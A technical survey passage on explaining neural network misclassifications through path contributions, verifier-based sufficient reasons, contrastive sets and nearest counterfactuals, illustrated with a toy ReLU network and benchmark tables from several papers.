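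Their quantitative tests measure how well each method ranks pixels. Insertion adds pixels to a blank image in order of importance and records how quickly the network's performance rises, so higher is better. Deletion removes them from the original image, so lower is better. One of the competing methods, input × gradient, gives the contributions from the region formula:

| Network | Insertion, selected paths | Insertion, region formula | Deletion, selected paths | Deletion, region formula |
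| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 0.936 | 0.883 | 0.179 | 0.215 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.805 | 0.689 | 0.179 | 0.180 |
| Small CIFAR10 network | 0.833 | 0.742 | 0.239 | 0.142 |

On all three networks, the selected paths had the best insertion score of the seven methods but not the best deletion score. The region formula was clearly better at deletion on the CIFAR10 network, which is the closest to the networks discussed here. Neither test measures the remainder, because a path can rank pixels well while accounting for only part of the network's score.

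### Large paths that cancel

At (1, 4) in the network of Lim and colleagues, x2 adds 4 to the score through u1 and subtracts 4 through u2. These contributions cancel, so the region formula there, −2·x1 + 5, doesn't include x2, and a small change in x2 has no effect on the score. If x2 falls below 3, u2 switches off and x2 has a weight of +1.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) addressed this problem by separating the positive and negative terms entering a unit and averaging the effect of each with and without the other. For a network that outputs the smaller of two inputs, this rule assigns half the output to each input, whereas the region formula would assign all of it to the smaller one. The averages show that both inputs matter, but they no longer describe how the network computed its score for that particular pair of inputs.

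Cancellation can also hide a whole unit when some of its onward routes raise the score and others lower it, leaving a total near 0. *AtP* (2024) discusses this in large language models, where a component's direct effect can offset its indirect effect through later layers, so a gradient-based estimate misses an important component. The paper proposes recomputing the estimate with the gradient through one later layer set to 0, which blocks the routes through that layer. In a small network, one can list the onward routes instead.

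Opposing contributions are common in larger networks. Melander and colleagues estimated the contributions of channels (groups of units that apply the same filter across an image) in ResNet-50. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, and this correlation weakened towards the output.

However, two large terms can cancel even when the network isn't weighing evidence for and against an answer. In *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) warn about superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Unrelated features then interfere with one another, and inhibition may only cancel that interference. In that case the path sum is still exact, but it would be wrong to interpret the terms as competing evidence.

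### Switching a unit off

A path's contribution is the amount it added to the score. Ablation, which means switching a unit off, shows what the network would have done without that unit. With h2 switched off, B's score rises from −2 to 3 and the answer becomes positive. This change of 5 equals the size of h2's contribution. The two always match for units in the last hidden layer, because switching one off doesn't affect any other hidden unit.

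In earlier layers, switching off a unit can change the score by a different amount than the path through that unit contributed. At (1, 7) in the network of Lim and colleagues, u1 contributes 6, u2 contributes −4 and the biases contribute +2 and −1, for a score of 3. Switching off u1 makes the z of v equal to −2, so v switches off too and the score becomes −1. The score falls by 4 rather than 6 because the contributions of u2 and the bias of v also disappear. Both figures are correct, but the path value describes the original calculation, and the drop of 4 compares it with a second calculation in which u1 is off.

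Ablation can also switch units on, which is a problem for methods that search for the smallest set of units able to reproduce an answer. Khakzar and colleagues demonstrated this with a pruning algorithm designed to select such units. On 1,000 images, about 69% of the units in the pathways it selected from VGG-16 had been off before pruning, so those pathways reproduced the answer by routes that had not carried the original signal. That figure is a worst case because of the algorithm's design, but about 8% of the units selected by an existing method, distillation guided routing, had also been off, even in its more favourable configuration.

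When researchers remove a component from a language model, later components often seem to compensate. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many of these components were already opposing the removed one, and that ablation only ends the opposition. They varied the strength of a component's signal stepwise in four language models. Of 81 later directions the signal could reach (such as single neurons), 68 responded along a clear straight line, and 52 of those opposed the signal. In a small ReLU network, the response is exactly linear until a unit switches on or off, and one can read the opposition from the path weights without any ablation.

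### Comparing an error with a corrected input

*Neural Networks Decoded* (Diallo, Belle and Patras, 2024) introduced TRACER, which explains a misclassification by contrasting it with a version of the input that the network classifies correctly. TRACER changes only the input, replacing features with a baseline value, and records how each layer responds. *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2024) instead intervenes on paths inside the hidden layers.

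In one example, AlexNet misclassified a handwritten digit. TRACER produced the same graph of layer groups for the digit and its corrected version, but the activations differed markedly, and many more features counted against the network's answer in the misclassified digit. In another example, a network classified traffic from a cyberattack as harmless. Features such as port numbers and the sizes of data transfers counted against that answer, but not by enough to prevent it.

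The recorded activations are exact, but most of what TRACER builds on them is approximate. Its results depend on the baseline that stands in for a missing feature. It merges neighbouring layers when their activations are similar enough, which may hide a small difference that decides how one input is classified. It estimates effects by converting layer outputs into probability distributions and measuring how far they diverge. A generative network then draws the corrected digit. Diallo and colleagues describe the differences between the two digits as the minimal modifications needed, but the generator is only trained to stay close to real examples of the target class, which doesn't guarantee a minimal change.

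The example network allows the same kind of comparison without estimates. Raising x2 from 1.5 to 3 changes B to (4, 3), which the network classifies as positive with a score of 2.5. The same two hidden units are on, so the active paths are the same and only their values differ. The contribution of h1 rises from 3.5 to 5 and that of h2 from −5 to −2. These changes account for the entire 4.5 increase in the score, two thirds of which comes from weaker suppression by h2.

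## Which features were enough to force the wrong answer?

Contributions and paths don't show which features could have been different without correcting the error. At A, x1 contributed 1 of the 4 points that the features supplied, but as long as x2 stays at 3, no value of x1 from 0 to 4 makes the network answer "negative".

### Sufficient reasons

This makes x2 = 3 a sufficient reason, or abductive explanation, for the answer at A. The definition involves an input v, a classifier f and a domain D, which is the set of inputs that the guarantee covers. A set S of features is a sufficient reason for the answer f(v) if

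for every x in D: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(v).

The domain is usually either every input within the features' permitted ranges or a box around v in which every feature is within ε of its value in v.

The set of all features is always a sufficient reason, but it explains nothing. A sufficient reason is minimal if dropping any one of its features breaks the guarantee. A minimal reason need not be the smallest one. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features. Holding x2 and x3 fixed forces the answer and neither does so alone, so the pair is minimal, but x1 also forces the answer by itself. Most software computes a minimal reason, not necessarily the smallest. According to *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024), finding the smallest one generally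 takes too much computation, because the search may have to cover exponentially many minimal ones.

The example network is simple enough to check by hand. The domain here is every input with both features between 0 and 4.

| Error | Scores with x1 held and x2 free | Scores with x2 held and x1 free | Minimal sufficient reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −2.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | x2 = 3 |
| B | −6.5 to 5.5 | −2 to 0.5 | x1 = 4 and x2 = 1.5 |
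| C | −1.5 to 2 | −3.5 to −0.5 | x2 = 1 |

With x2 held at 3, h1 is on for every x1. The score is x1 + 0.5 until h2 switches on at x1 = 3, and 6.5 − x1 after that, so it never falls below 0.5. The network therefore answers "positive" whenever x2 is 3. As well as A, it misclassifies any other input with x2 = 3 that people have labelled negative.

At B, neither feature is enough. Lowering x1 to 1.5 gives a score of 0.5, and raising x2 to 4 gives 5.5.

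C is the most surprising case because x2 = 1 alone forces the miss, although both features contribute 0 in the region formula. That formula covers only inputs where both hidden units are off, while the sufficient reason covers the whole range of x1. When x2 = 1, both units switch on once x1 passes 1. Above that point, h1 and h2 are equal, and h2 counts twice as much against a positive answer as h1 counts for it, so raising x1 further only lowers the score.

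### Finding a sufficient reason with a verifier

A simple deletion algorithm finds a minimal sufficient reason in any network that a verifier can handle. Bassan and colleagues describe the standard version:

1. Hold every feature at its value.
2. Release one feature and ask the verifier whether any input in the domain that matches the held features gets a different answer.
3. If the verifier proves that none does, leave the feature free. If it finds a counterexample, hold the feature again.
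4. Repeat with the next feature until all have had a turn.

At A, the wrong answer can still be proved to hold after x1 is released. Releasing x2 as well allows a counterexample such as (1, 0), so x2 stays fixed. One pass through the features is enough because releasing more features only adds inputs to check, so a feature that was needed when many others were held fixed is still needed when fewer are.

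When an answer has several minimal reasons, the order in which the algorithm tries to release the features determines which one it finds. In Bassan and colleagues' tests on a digit classifier, the reasons averaged 153 pixels when the algorithm started with the pixels that affected the output least, and 231 when it went through the pixels in their ordinary order.

To answer a query, the verifier needs the network as a list of constraints. The weighted sums are already linear equations, so only the ReLUs need special treatment. In *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which decides whether a logical formula about numbers can be true. They write each ReLU as an if-then-else term that depends on whether its input z is above 0.

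A mixed-integer solver accepts only linear constraints, but it allows some variables to be whole numbers. One standard encoding gives each ReLU a switch d, which must be 0 or 1. If z always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, four inequalities describe the unit's output h:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ U·d, h ≤ z − L·(1 − d).

The inequalities force h to equal z when d = 1 and 0 when d = 0. For h1 in the example network, z ranges from −2 to 6, so the last two inequalities become h1 ≤ 6·d and h1 ≤ x1 + x2 − 2·d.

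To check the sufficient reason for A, we give the solver these inequalities for both units, add x2 = 3 and 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 4, and ask for a solution with a score of 0 or less. No solution exists, which proves that x2 = 3 is sufficient. The two switches have four combinations, but the solver can discard two of them because h1 can't be off when x2 is 3.

With several classes, the verifier has to rule out every class other than the network's answer. Wu and colleagues start with the one that has the highest output, since it is the most likely to yield a counterexample, and finding one ends the query.

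### Contrastive sets

A contrastive set is instead a minimal set of features that can change the prediction when they take other values in their domains and the rest stay fixed (*SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, 2021). A has one contrastive set, {x2}. B has two, {x1} and {x2}, because changing either feature alone can correct the answer.

*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) gives a rule for deriving each kind of set from the other. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. The minimal sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of all the contrastive sets, and the reverse is also true.

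If the held features include none of the features in some contrastive set, that whole set is free and the answer can change. If they include at least one feature from every contrastive set, the free features can't contain a whole one, so the answer can't change. At B, the contrastive sets are {x1} and {x2}, so a sufficient reason must contain both features. We can also recover the contrastive sets from the minimal reasons. The only minimal reason at B is {x1, x2}, and the smallest sets that share a feature with it are {x1} and {x2}. At A, {x2} is both the only minimal reason and the only contrastive set.

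An example by Kolárik and colleagues shows how the rule works when there is more than one reason. Their network has three features, each between 0 and 4, and computes h1 = max(0, 2·x1 + x3) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1 − x3). It chooses the first class if h1 is at least 4·h2. At (1, 1, 3) it chooses the first class, and x1 and x3 together form a minimal sufficient reason. Checking the other combinations shows that any two of the three features are enough and that no single feature is. The contrastive sets are the same three pairs, and any two of the pairs share a feature, as the rule requires.

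By this rule, if changing one feature alone can alter the answer, that feature belongs to every sufficient reason, so an algorithm can keep it without further queries. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, collecting contrastive sets and computing their smallest hitting set is often faster than searching for the smallest sufficient reason directly.

When there are several classes, changing the features in a contrastive set might only turn one wrong answer into another. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* notes that one can require the change to reach a particular class, which here would be the right one. Holding the features of a matching sufficient reason fixed then guarantees only that the network's answer is wrong, not which wrong answer it gives. This weaker guarantee may be closer to what someone investigating an error wants to know.

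### The domain changes the answer

A larger domain contains more possible counterexamples, so a set that is sufficient on a small domain may fail on a larger one. The example network shows this clearly if each feature may move by at most ε from its original value, while staying between 0 and 4:

| Radius ε | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | no features needed | no features needed | no features needed |
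| 0.8 | x1 alone or x2 alone | x2 alone | x1 alone or x2 alone |
| 1.8 | x2 alone | x2 alone | x2 alone |
| Full domain | x2 alone | both features | x2 alone |

At a radius of 0.4, no permitted change corrects any of the errors, so the empty set is a sufficient reason for each. This doesn't mean that the features didn't matter. At 0.8, A has two minimal reasons, x1 alone and x2 alone, and the deletion algorithm returns whichever it tries to delete later. Only one of them is still sufficient on the full domain.

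Trained networks behave the same way. Bassan and colleagues varied the radius for their digit classifier, whose pixels range from 0 to 1. The average reason grew from 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007 to 153 at 0.010 and 219 at 0.012. A reason at 0.010 guarantees only that the answer stays the same if the free pixels change by no more than 1% of the brightness range, not that the network could recognise the digit from the pixels in the reason alone.

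The full domain has the opposite problem, since it may contain inputs that could never occur. Suppose the two features of a real input always differ by at least 0.5, as they do at A, B and C. With x2 held at 1.5, the network outputs "positive" only if x1 is strictly between 1 and 2, where the features differ by less than 0.5. If we exclude these impossible inputs, x2 = 1.5 alone forces the false negative at B, whereas on the full domain x1 was also part of the reason.

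Images make this problem much worse, because most combinations of pixel values look like noise, and a single noisy picture with a different answer is enough to keep a pixel in the reason. Marques-Silva describes research on adding constraints that restrict which inputs count. Such constraints can shorten sufficient reasons, but they also rule out corrections. In the example, changing x1 alone can no longer correct B, so {x1} is no longer a contrastive set. The guarantee also depends on the constraint being true. If a real input with x1 = 1.5 and x2 = 1.5 occurred, the network would output "positive", contrary to the shorter reason.

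A small radius excludes many impossible inputs without the need to write down constraints. It also excludes realistic ones, such as the same digit written slightly further to the left, because many pixels change completely.

### From circuits to verifiers

Marques-Silva traces this field to two research teams that worked independently. One team, Shih, Choi and Darwiche, compiles a classifier into a logical circuit from which a program can extract explanations efficiently. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) extends this to networks whose inputs and units take only two values. It compiles each unit into a Boolean circuit and joins the circuits. The joined circuit may not support fast queries, even though each unit's circuit does, so a further step converts it into a sentential decision diagram, a kind of circuit that supports them.

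Marques-Silva's toy unit is a logical "or" when its inputs are 0 or 1. Its circuit makes it obvious that either feature is a sufficient reason for the answer 1 at (1, 1), and that both are needed for the answer 0 at (0, 0). Once compiled, the same circuit works for every input, which would be useful for someone with many errors to explain. But the method doesn't carry over directly to continuous features, where a circuit would need to represent thresholds on sums of real numbers.

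The other line began with *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018), by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva. Wu and colleagues credit it as the first to compute such explanations for neural networks by encoding the network as constraints for a solver. The method handles continuous features and needs no compilation, but each explanation requires a new series of solver queries. Marques-Silva recalls that the experiments in both teams' earliest work raised doubts about whether the approach was practical. Much of the later research therefore tries to use fewer or easier queries.

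### VeriX+

VeriX+, by Wu and colleagues, improves on their earlier VeriX, which released pixels one at a time. It first works out a better order for releasing pixels. For each pixel, it varies that pixel alone within the radius and computes a lower bound on the output for the predicted class. Pixels that leave this bound high are probably irrelevant, so VeriX+ tries to release them first.

It then tests pixels in groups. It tries to release half of them with one query. If the verifier proves that the answer can't change, the whole half can be released. Otherwise, it splits the half and tries again. This binary search gives the same reason as one-by-one deletion in the same order. An alternative called QuickXplain also tests the second half before splitting the first, which can produce a smaller reason but takes longer.

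Wu and colleagues tested fully connected networks with two hidden layers of ten ReLU units each, so they are small by the standard used here. They used the first 100 test images of each dataset and left out any that needed no features. The radius was 5% for digits and 1% for the other two:

| Images | VeriX | VeriX+ with binary search | VeriX+ with QuickXplain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (784 pixels) | 187 pixels, 92 s | 180 pixels, 28 s | 179 pixels, 32 s |
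| Traffic signs (1,024 pixels) | 529 pixels, 615 s | 334 pixels, 150 s | 333 pixels, 196 s |
| Colour photographs (1,024 pixels) | 589 pixels, 438 s | 466 pixels, 239 s | 466 pixels, 317 s |

The new order accounts for nearly all of the reduction in size, and the binary search accounts for most of the time saved. For digits, the size of the reasons hardly changed, and Wu and colleagues suspect that the original ones were already close to the smallest possible.

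Even with only 20 hidden units, a typical reason contains between a quarter and a half of the image. Misclassified digits, which are the ones people most want explained, tend to need more pixels than correctly classified ones. Wu and colleagues use this difference to flag likely errors.

### Working with a simplified network

Bassan and colleagues save time by making each query easier. They merge hidden units that behave similarly, which gives a smaller network whose outputs are ranges guaranteed to contain the original network's outputs. So if a set of features forces the smaller network's answer, it also forces the original's.

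A query can fail on the merged network even when the claim is true of the original, because the ranges may be too wide to prove it. When a query fails, the algorithm runs the counterexample through the original network. If the original network's answer changes, the feature has to stay. If it doesn't, the algorithm splits some of the merged units and tries again with a slightly larger network. It starts with 10% of the units and adds another 10% each time.

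Their digit classifier has seven hidden layers of 200 sigmoid units, far more than the networks of Wu and colleagues have. The average time per explanation fell from 208 seconds to 122. Within a 100-second limit, the method reduced the reason to 204 pixels on average, compared with 409 for ordinary deletion. Stopping early is safe because every intermediate set of pixels is already enough to force the wrong answer, although it may include pixels that more time would have removed.

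Bassan and colleagues compared the reasons with boxes people had drawn around traffic signs. About 93% of the pixels in their reasons lay inside the boxes, compared with 60% for Anchors. This suggests the network mostly relied on the sign itself. For a misclassified sign, the same check could show whether the background helped force the error.

### FAME

FAME, by Boumazouza and colleagues, releases many features at once without choosing an order first. This is hard because two features can each be safe to release alone but not together. At A with a radius of 0.8, for instance, releasing either x1 or x2 leaves the answer fixed, but releasing both allows the point (0.2, 2.2), where the score is −0.1.

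FAME computes linear bounds on how much each rival class could gain on the predicted class, and from these the most that each feature could contribute to that gain. It can release a group of features together if their worst-case contributions add up to no more than the available margin. At A with a radius of 0.8, the same linear formula holds in the entire box, so the calculation is exact. The margin is the score, 1.5. Each feature has a weight of 1, so it can lower the score by 0.8. FAME can therefore release one feature but not two, which together could lower the score by 1.6.

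Choosing the largest group of features that fits every rival's budget is a knapsack problem, where the aim is to pack as many items as possible without exceeding a limit. FAME solves it approximately by first releasing the features that use the least budget. It then recomputes the bounds with those features released and looks for more. The bounds become loose when the box spans many linear regions, so FAME may keep features it could have released. An optional final run of VeriX+ with an exact verifier removes these.

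Boumazouza and colleagues tested networks that Wu and colleagues had trained, with the same radii:

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME followed by VeriX+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
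| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

FAME alone was faster on all four networks. Boumazouza and colleagues also describe its reasons as consistently smaller, but on the fully connected traffic-sign network they were larger. The final run of VeriX+ didn't help there because the reasons were already almost minimal (few features could be removed from them), although other, smaller reasons existed.

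The VeriX+ figures also differ between the two papers. On the fully connected digit network, Wu and colleagues found an average of 180 pixels, while Boumazouza and colleagues found 280. Neither paper explains this difference, and using different computers could explain a difference in time but not in size. Comparing methods within one of these tables is therefore safer than comparing them between tables.

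FAME also produced reasons for a small residual network trained on colour photographs, on which VeriX+ with an exact verifier ran out of time or memory. But FAME released only 241 of the 1,024 pixels on average, leaving more than three quarters of the image in the reason. Reasons that large are still valid guarantees, but they explain little about which pixels mattered.

### Ranges and relations between features

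All of these methods either hold a feature at exactly one value or release it completely, which can hide how far a held feature could vary and still force the same answer. At A, any x2 above 2.5 would have forced a positive answer, and at C, any x2 up to 1.25 would have forced a negative one. At B, x2 is 1.5, which is between these limits, so the answer also depends on x1.

Kolárik and colleagues discuss interval explanations, which give each held feature a range. The usual algorithm starts from a minimal sufficient reason and widens one feature's range as far as possible before moving on to the next, so the order matters again. At B, widening x1 first gives 2 to 4 for x1 and then 0 to 1.5 for x2. Widening x2 first gives 0 to about 2.17 for x2 but leaves x1 fixed at 4.

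*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) goes further and allows any formula that guarantees the answer. For B, one such formula is 3·x2 − x1 ≤ 2.5. Every input in the domain that satisfies it gets a negative answer. The formula shows that x2 was too low relative to x1, which B's two fixed values could not show.

This formula means that B's region formula is at most 0. It is also valid outside B's region, but that requires a separate proof. The same step fails for A because the resulting condition, x1 + x2 > 2.5, also holds at B, which the network classifies as negative. A correct formula for A must also require 3·x2 − x1 > 2.5. Together, the two conditions describe every input the network classifies as positive, so they explain A by describing the network's entire decision rule.

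The method finds such formulas automatically with Craig interpolation. The solver first proves that the original input can't receive a different answer. An interpolation algorithm then extracts from the proof a condition on the features. The original input satisfies this condition, and every input that satisfies it gets the same answer. Different algorithms extract narrower or wider conditions from the same proof. One can also shorten the condition until every remaining part is needed, but *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* warns that this may take considerably longer.

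Kolárik and colleagues applied their tool, SpEXplAIn, to a network with 50 hidden units that predicts heart-attack risk from 13 medical features. Its formulas followed the network's decision boundary much more closely than intervals did and showed, for example, how age and blood pressure jointly affected the prediction. The tool was less sensitive than VeriX to the number of input features but more sensitive to the number of hidden layers. The formulas are harder to read than intervals because a formula may combine all 13 features in several inequalities, so Kolárik and colleagues rely on plots of two features at a time to interpret them. A plot that fixes the other 11 features is exact only for those 11 values.

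## What is the smallest change that would have given the right answer?

The contrastive set {x2} at B would be the same whether x2 had to rise by 0.1 or by 2. A counterfactual supplies the missing distance, and the usual choice is the correctly classified input nearest to the original. (Changing the network instead of the input is a separate problem, called repair.)

### The nearest corrected input

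For a misclassified input v, the task is to

minimise d(x, v) over every x in D for which the network gives the right answer,

where d is a measure of distance and D is the domain. For a false positive the condition is score(x) ≤ 0, and for a false negative it is score(x) > 0. With several classes, the right class's output must be higher than all the others.

Here are the solutions for the three errors, using Euclidean (straight-line) distance and letting both features range from 0 to 4. The last two columns give the distance when only one feature may change:

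| Error | Nearest boundary point | Distance | Changing x2 alone | Changing x1 alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (0.25, 2.25) | 1.06 | 1.5 | impossible |
| B | (3.8, 2.1) | 0.63 | 0.67 | 2 |
| C | (1, 1.5) | 0.71 | 1 | impossible |

The score is exactly 0 at each boundary point, and the network counts 0 as negative. B and C therefore have to move just past their boundary points to become positive. A is already correct at its boundary point, but a rounding error could push the score above or below 0, so it is safer to move A slightly past it too. The search method in *DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) allows for a small margin of this kind.

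A and B don't need a solver. If w is the list of weights in the region formula and ‖w‖ is its length, the nearest point at which the formula gives 0 is

x = v − (score / ‖w‖²)·w,

at a distance of |score| / ‖w‖. At A, w is (1, 1), so both features fall by 1.5/2 = 0.75. At B, w is (−1, 3) and the score is −2, so x1 falls by 0.2 and x2 rises by 0.6. Both corrections are closer than the edge of the region, which is 1.41 away at A and 1.77 away at B. The region formula is therefore exact for every input that is closer still, and none of those inputs gets a different answer. So these are the nearest corrections in the whole domain.

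This doesn't work for C, where w is (0, 0). The correction has to enter A's region at (0.75, 1.25), where h1 switches on, and then go the same distance again before the score reaches 0.

### Complete solvers and gradient search

For most errors in larger networks, the nearest correction lies outside the region, or we can't rule out that it does. A mixed-integer solver can handle these cases. We give it the same ReLU inequalities we used for sufficient reasons, require the right answer, and minimize the distance from the original input. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes (Manhattan distance), the problem is linear apart from the on/off switches. Euclidean distance makes the objective quadratic, which many solvers also accept.

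The solver tracks the best correction so far and a lower bound on the distance of any correction it might have missed. It raises the bound by setting a switch to 0 or 1 to split the problem into cases, then discarding the cases that can't beat the best correction. Once the bound reaches the best distance, no closer correction exists. For C, no input gets a positive answer while h1 is off, which leaves two of the four cases. With only h1 on, the nearest boundary point is 0.71 away. With both units on, it is 0.79 away, at (1.25, 1.25). The minimum is therefore 0.71.

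Gradient search gives no such lower bound. *CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell introduced in 2017. It uses gradient descent to minimize the sum of the distance from the original input and a penalty for the wrong answer. At C the score has no gradient, so the search never moves. The search can also find a correction that isn't the nearest. At (2, 3) the score is 2.5, and following the gradient leads to (0.75, 1.75), which is 1.77 away. The answer is negative at (2.45, 1.65), only 1.42 away, but h2 is on there and off at (2, 3), so the gradient at (2, 3) doesn't reflect h2's effect.

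Bilkhoo and colleagues compared the solver with gradient search on networks with 50 hidden units. On Californian housing data with eight features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, the solver's corrections had an average Manhattan distance of 0.02, against 0.08 for gradient search. On German credit data, the solver always produced the required answer, while gradient search did so only 84% of the time. Gradient search still had the lower average distance on the credit data, 0.40 against 1.69. The solver finds the smallest valid change, so gradient search couldn't have a lower average if both met the same requirements. Bilkhoo and colleagues attribute the difference to invalid counterfactuals. The solver also had to give each categorical feature a permitted value, which makes its changes larger.

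Pal and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 9,000 combinations of input and distance measure and networks of 2 to 32 layers. DASH, a heuristic that combines gradients with single-feature moves and searches from many points at once, came within 5% of the shortest distance found by any heuristic in 94.6% of cases, compared with 41.1% for its best gradient-based competitor. Exact solvers proved a minimum within the time limit in 3,448 cases, and DASH was within 1% of it in 82.7% of those. So a good heuristic is often nearly optimal, but nobody can tell for which inputs without a proof. Finding the minimum is NP-hard for ReLU networks, and *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) shows that even approximating it can be hard.

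### PICE

Villani, Albini and colleagues (2024), in *PICE*, find the nearest correction by listing the network's linear regions first. The method has three steps:

1. Find every activation pattern that some input produces. PICE builds the patterns one unit at a time and uses linear programming to check whether any input fits. If no input fits a partial pattern, it skips every pattern that contains it.
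2. Cut each region along the decision boundary, so that every piece has a single answer.
3. Find the nearest piece with the desired answer, and the nearest point in that piece.

The example network has four regions. The decision boundary cuts two of them, leaving two positive pieces and four negative ones. For C, PICE would compare the two positive pieces, which are 0.71 and 0.79 away, and choose the nearer one. The regions don't depend on the input, so the same list can be used for every error the network makes.

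Villani and colleagues prove that PICE always finds the nearest differently classified point if one exists. They say that earlier mixed-integer work by Mohammadi and colleagues doesn't guarantee this, but Pal and colleagues describe that work as computing nearest counterfactuals with guarantees. Pal and colleagues' description seems right for a complete solver that runs to the end.

The experiments used four tabular datasets and networks with three layers of seven units. These are the average distances and times on two of the datasets:

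| Method | Income data | Time | Loan data | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PICE | 0.064 | 64 s | 0.015 | 42 s |
| PICE, regions containing data only | 0.064 | 0.5 s | 0.015 | 0.5 s |
| PICE, regions found by sampling | 0.507 | 0.7 s | 4.528 | 0.7 s |
| Gradient search (Wachter et al.) | 0.687 | 0.3 s | 0.087 | 0.01 s |

On the loan data, the sampling variant's corrections were about 300 times as far away as the nearest ones, and much further than those from gradient search, although Villani and colleagues describe the variant as competitive on distance. The variant that searches only regions containing data matched the full method's average distance on both datasets in about a hundredth of the time. However, the theorem doesn't cover this variant, which would miss the nearest correction if it lay in a region without data.

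The nearest correction can be hard to use as an explanation because it tends to change every feature slightly. On the loan data, it changed 64 features on average. A sparse variant of PICE changed only three, but the average distance rose from 0.015 to 2.1, and it found no correction for 13% of inputs. B is a milder case. Changing x1 as well as x2 reduces the distance only from 0.67 to 0.63, so I expect most people would prefer the change to x2 alone.

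The smallest correction is also fragile because it lies exactly on the decision boundary, where a slight disturbance has about an even chance of undoing it. When Villani and colleagues sampled points in a tiny box around each correction on the income data, only 50.1% of the points kept the new answer. Moving the correction a little further along the same line raised this to 98.8%.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, look for corrections that hold for more than a single point. Their conjunctive counterfactual gives new values to some features, keeps others at their original values and lets the rest vary, with a proof that the answer changes whatever values the rest take. We already have one for C. The sufficient reason at A was x2 = 3, so raising x2 to 3 at C gives a positive answer whatever x1 is. This guarantee requires raising x2 by 2,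 while the nearest correction is only 0.71 away. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that, in general, a sufficient reason for the corrected input shows which of the new values matter and which of the old ones have to stay.

### "Why" and "why not" explanations

Listing every region is slow, and explaining one error may require only a few of them. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) starts from the region that contains the input and works outwards.

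Their "why" explanation is a list of inequalities. It combines those that define the region with those that make the network's answer win. Any inequality that the others imply is then removed. At A, the list starts as x1 + x2 > 2, x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 > 2.5. To test the first inequality, a linear program finds the lowest value of x1 + x2 that the other two allow. This is 2.5, which is above 2, so the first inequality is redundant. The explanation for A is therefore x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 > 2.5.

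Woods and colleagues call such a list minimally complete. Every inequality in it is needed to describe which inputs in that region get that answer, but some may not be needed to guarantee the answer. At C, for example, the algorithm returns x1 + x2 ≤ 2 and x1 ≤ x2. The first inequality is enough by itself, because it keeps h1 off and h2 can only lower the score.

To produce the "why not" explanation, the algorithm first checks whether the desired answer occurs anywhere in the same region. It does for A and B, so the explanation is the comparison between the two classes, which at A is x1 + x2 − 2.5 > 0. If the answer doesn't occur there, the algorithm tries every pattern that differs by one unit, then by two, and so on until one allows the answer. It then returns the inequalities of the units that flipped. For C it flips h1 and returns x1 + x2 ≤ 2. This correctly identifies h1 as the unit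 that has to switch on, but leaves out that h1 must also exceed 0.5.

Woods and colleagues describe the result as the closest region and the smallest set of distinguishing constraints. Both descriptions refer to the number of flipped units, not the distance between inputs. At (2, 3), the algorithm finds negative answers in the same region and stops without flipping any units. The nearest of these is 1.77 away, while the nearest correction overall is 1.42 away and requires one flip. In networks with more than one hidden layer, the number of flips may also understate how many inequalities differ between regions, because flipping a unit in an early layer changes the inequalities for later units.

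The paper contains no experiments. Woods and colleagues published their code and argue that the search will usually end quickly, but they report no running times, trained networks or user tests. They say the explanations are arguably not very satisfying, because the inequalities are numerous and complex, and that users and regulators still need to assess the explanations.

### Is the nearest correction plausible?

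A correction can be provably the nearest and still be uninformative. It may be an adversarial perturbation, a change so small or so odd that no person would think it relevant to the right answer. This is especially common with images, where changes to a few pixels that nobody would notice can switch the class. Such a correction shows that the network was close to giving the right answer, but not what it failed to recognise. The new input is also unlabelled, so the answer that was right for the original could be wrong for it.

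In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice of distance determines whether a minimal change is meaningful or adversarial, and they replace ordinary distance with one based on perception. *Manifold-Aligned Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks* (2024) keeps ordinary distance but restricts the search by adding the Local Outlier Factor to the solver's constraints. This factor measures how isolated a point is from its neighbours in the data.

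CONFEX restricts the search with conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's answer into a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Conformal prediction uses calibration data, which are labelled examples the network wasn't trained on. For each example, it subtracts the true class's output from the highest output among the other classes. It then picks a threshold q that about 90% of these differences don't exceed. For a new input, it calculates the same difference for each class, treating that class as the true one, and keeps the classes whose difference is at most q.

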